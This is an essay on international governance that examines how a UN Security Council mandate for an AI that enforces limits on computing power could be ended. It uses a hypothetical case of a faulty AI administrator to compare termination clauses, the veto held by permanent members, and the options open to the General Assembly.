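Suppose an AI administrator takes office in January 2030. It estimates each data centre's computing power from its electricity use and makes the same allowance for cooling everywhere. In March 2031 engineers discover that this is a mistake, because data centres in hot countries use more electricity for cooling. The AI has overestimated the computing power of those in India and Nigeria and banned both countries from importing chips. It has also underestimated the computing power of those in Siberia. Fourteen members of the Council want to end the mandate, and Russia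 wants to keep it.

| How the mandate ends | Can Russia keep the faulty AI in office? | Could one permanent member end a sound AI? |
|---|---|---|
| By a Council decision, as in the original clause (E) | Yes, indefinitely | No |
| After two years, unless the Council renews it | Only until January 2032 | Yes, at each renewal |
| When outside auditors report a serious fault | No, unless it can block their appointment | No |
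| By snapback, after notice from any one state | For thirty days | Yes, in thirty days |
| When twelve Council members request it in writing | No | No |

Under the original clause (E), the Council votes fourteen to one to end the mandate, but Russia's veto keeps the AI in place. The fourteen can try again every year, and Russia can veto each time. India and Nigeria can only disobey or wait for Russia to change its mind.

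An end date would limit the damage to ten more months, since Russia could not renew the mandate alone. But renewal votes also put good institutions at risk. In February 1999 China vetoed the extension of a UN force that had helped to keep Macedonia out of the Yugoslav wars. China said the situation there was stable, but most other governments thought the real reason was that Macedonia had just recognised Taiwan. A permanent member could use each renewal of an AI's mandate to demand a favour or another exemption.

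Auditors could end the mandate soon after the engineers found the mistake. The resolution would have to define a serious fault, for instance as errors in more than two per cent of the AI's penalties. The General Assembly should choose the auditors so that Russia could not block their appointment. This trigger works for a technical fault, but much less well if the AI does exactly what its mandate says and most countries have come to regard it as unjust.

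With snapback, India could give notice on 3 March, and the mandate would end thirty days later because only Russia would vote to continue it. But if the AI were working properly and found that the United States had broken the limit, the United States could give notice, veto the resolution to continue the mandate, and so end it within a month. Requiring a group of states to give notice together would help, because the United States would then need allies to start the process.

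Written requests from twelve Council members would end the faulty mandate at once, and no single state could use them to end a sound one. The number matters. There are ten elected members, so a threshold of nine would let them remove the AI without the agreement of any permanent member, which the five would be unlikely to accept. Twelve requests would have to include at least two permanent members. A version of clause (E) could combine this with an end date:

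*(E) Decides that this mandate shall end two years after the adoption of this resolution unless the Council renews it; that it shall end sooner if twelve members of the Council, or two thirds of the Members of the United Nations, request this in writing to the Secretary-General; and that in that case human inspectors shall supervise the limits in the annex until the original end date;*

The last part would prevent a race to train larger systems from starting the day the AI's mandate ended. It would also require the UN to keep enough inspectors to take over, which would be expensive while they had little to do.

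### The case against five-state control

Even a better-drafted resolution would leave the complaint that these five states should not have this power at all. The other 188 UN members have no veto. About a quarter of the world's people live in the five, most of them in China. India, the most populous country, has no permanent seat, and 54 African countries share three elected seats. Only four African states were among the UN's 51 founding members, because European empires ruled most of the continent in 1945. A Nigerian government could reasonably ask why a settlement made before Nigeria was independent should determine who can switch off an AI that regulates its data centres.

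The wider membership already distrusts the Council as a lawmaker. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011) quotes Nepal's delegate, who complained during the 2004 debate on resolution 1540 that the Council's "opaque and exclusive" decision-making did not inspire much confidence. The panel discussion in Chesterman's report reached the compromise that legislation by the few might be necessary, but only with "the ongoing consent of the many". Clause (E) fails that test because the many cannot withdraw their consent.

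Defenders of the veto reply that no international order lasts without the strongest powers. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Japan, Germany and Italy left when it obstructed them. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, smaller countries fought the veto and lost. Tom Connally, an American senator, recalled tearing up a copy of the draft Charter in front of them to show that defeating the veto would mean destroying the Charter. A limit on computing power that the United States and China rejected would be close to useless, so it seems sensible to require their agreement before the system starts.

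This is a good argument for requiring the consent of the United States and China, but a weaker one for keeping the veto of all five permanent members, because power over AI is distributed differently from power in 1945. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. None of them has a permanent seat, and Taiwan is not a UN member. If the veto were based on control of the technology, some of them would have a stronger claim to it than Britain or Russia.

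The reply also supports the ordinary veto better than the reverse one. The founders wanted to keep the UN from being drawn into a war with a great power, and removing an AI does not force any great power to do anything. A permanent member could answer that it stopped training larger systems only because the AI was watching its rivals, and so needs assurance that other states cannot remove the AI overnight. That concern is fair, but a period of human inspection would meet most of it, and it does not justify a right to keep the AI for ever.

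### What the other members could do

The Charter's rule that a party to a dispute must abstain would hardly help, because it does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII. States have seldom followed the rule even where it does apply, and Köchler lists evading it as another abuse of the veto. Peters notes in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions about its own military activities in Ukraine, in 2014 and 2022. The five permanent members could promise, when they created the AI, to abstain from votes on orders against themselves. The promise would have some political weight, but the Council would probably still have to count a no vote from a state that broke it.

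The General Assembly has made vetoes more embarrassing by debating them. Under resolution 76/262, which it adopted without a vote in April 2022, the Assembly meets within ten working days of any veto and invites the Council to report on what happened. It cannot overturn the veto, and the procedure starts only when a member casts one. With a reverse veto, the other members may never propose the resolution because they know they will lose, as happened over Iraq. A possible remedy, modelled on resolution 2231, is for clause (E) to require the Council's president to put the mandate to a vote every year. A member that wanted to keep a faulty AI would then have to say so in public and explain itself to 192 other governments.

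The sponsors could also provide that clause (C) would take effect only after the Assembly had endorsed it by two thirds of the votes cast. This would give the wider membership a say in creating the AI, though not in ending it. A two-thirds majority would be hard to reach. In the November 2026 committee vote on a much milder AI text, only 58 per cent of the states that voted yes or no were in favour.

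If a permanent member vetoed the whole project, the General Assembly could still act alone, but it cannot bind states. Since 1950 it has claimed the right to recommend collective measures when a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to the peace. In December 2016, after Russian vetoes over Syria, it voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up a body to collect evidence of crimes there. It could create an AI monitor in much the same way, but only as an adviser. The monitor could publish its findings about data centres, and governments could use them as they liked.

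Only a Charter amendment could change the veto itself. Article 109 allows a general conference to review the Charter if two thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Council vote to hold one. No permanent member can veto the conference, but any change it proposed would need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment under Article 108, including those of all five permanent members. *Veto Power in the Security Council* (2013) counts only three amendments in sixty years.

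The five permanent members can give way, as they did on one of the three Charter amendments. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen by adding elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five had ratified the change by the end of August 1965, under pressure from the many African and Asian states that had recently joined the UN. But the amendment did not affect the veto, which the permanent members have held for eighty years and will not give up easily.

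Reform could also make the reverse veto worse. Since 2005, African governments have asked for at least two permanent seats with the same rights as the existing ones, and India also wants one. If three new members had a veto, eight states instead of five could each block the removal of a faulty AI. New permanent seats would make the Council fairer when it created a mandate, but would also increase the need for a proper end date.
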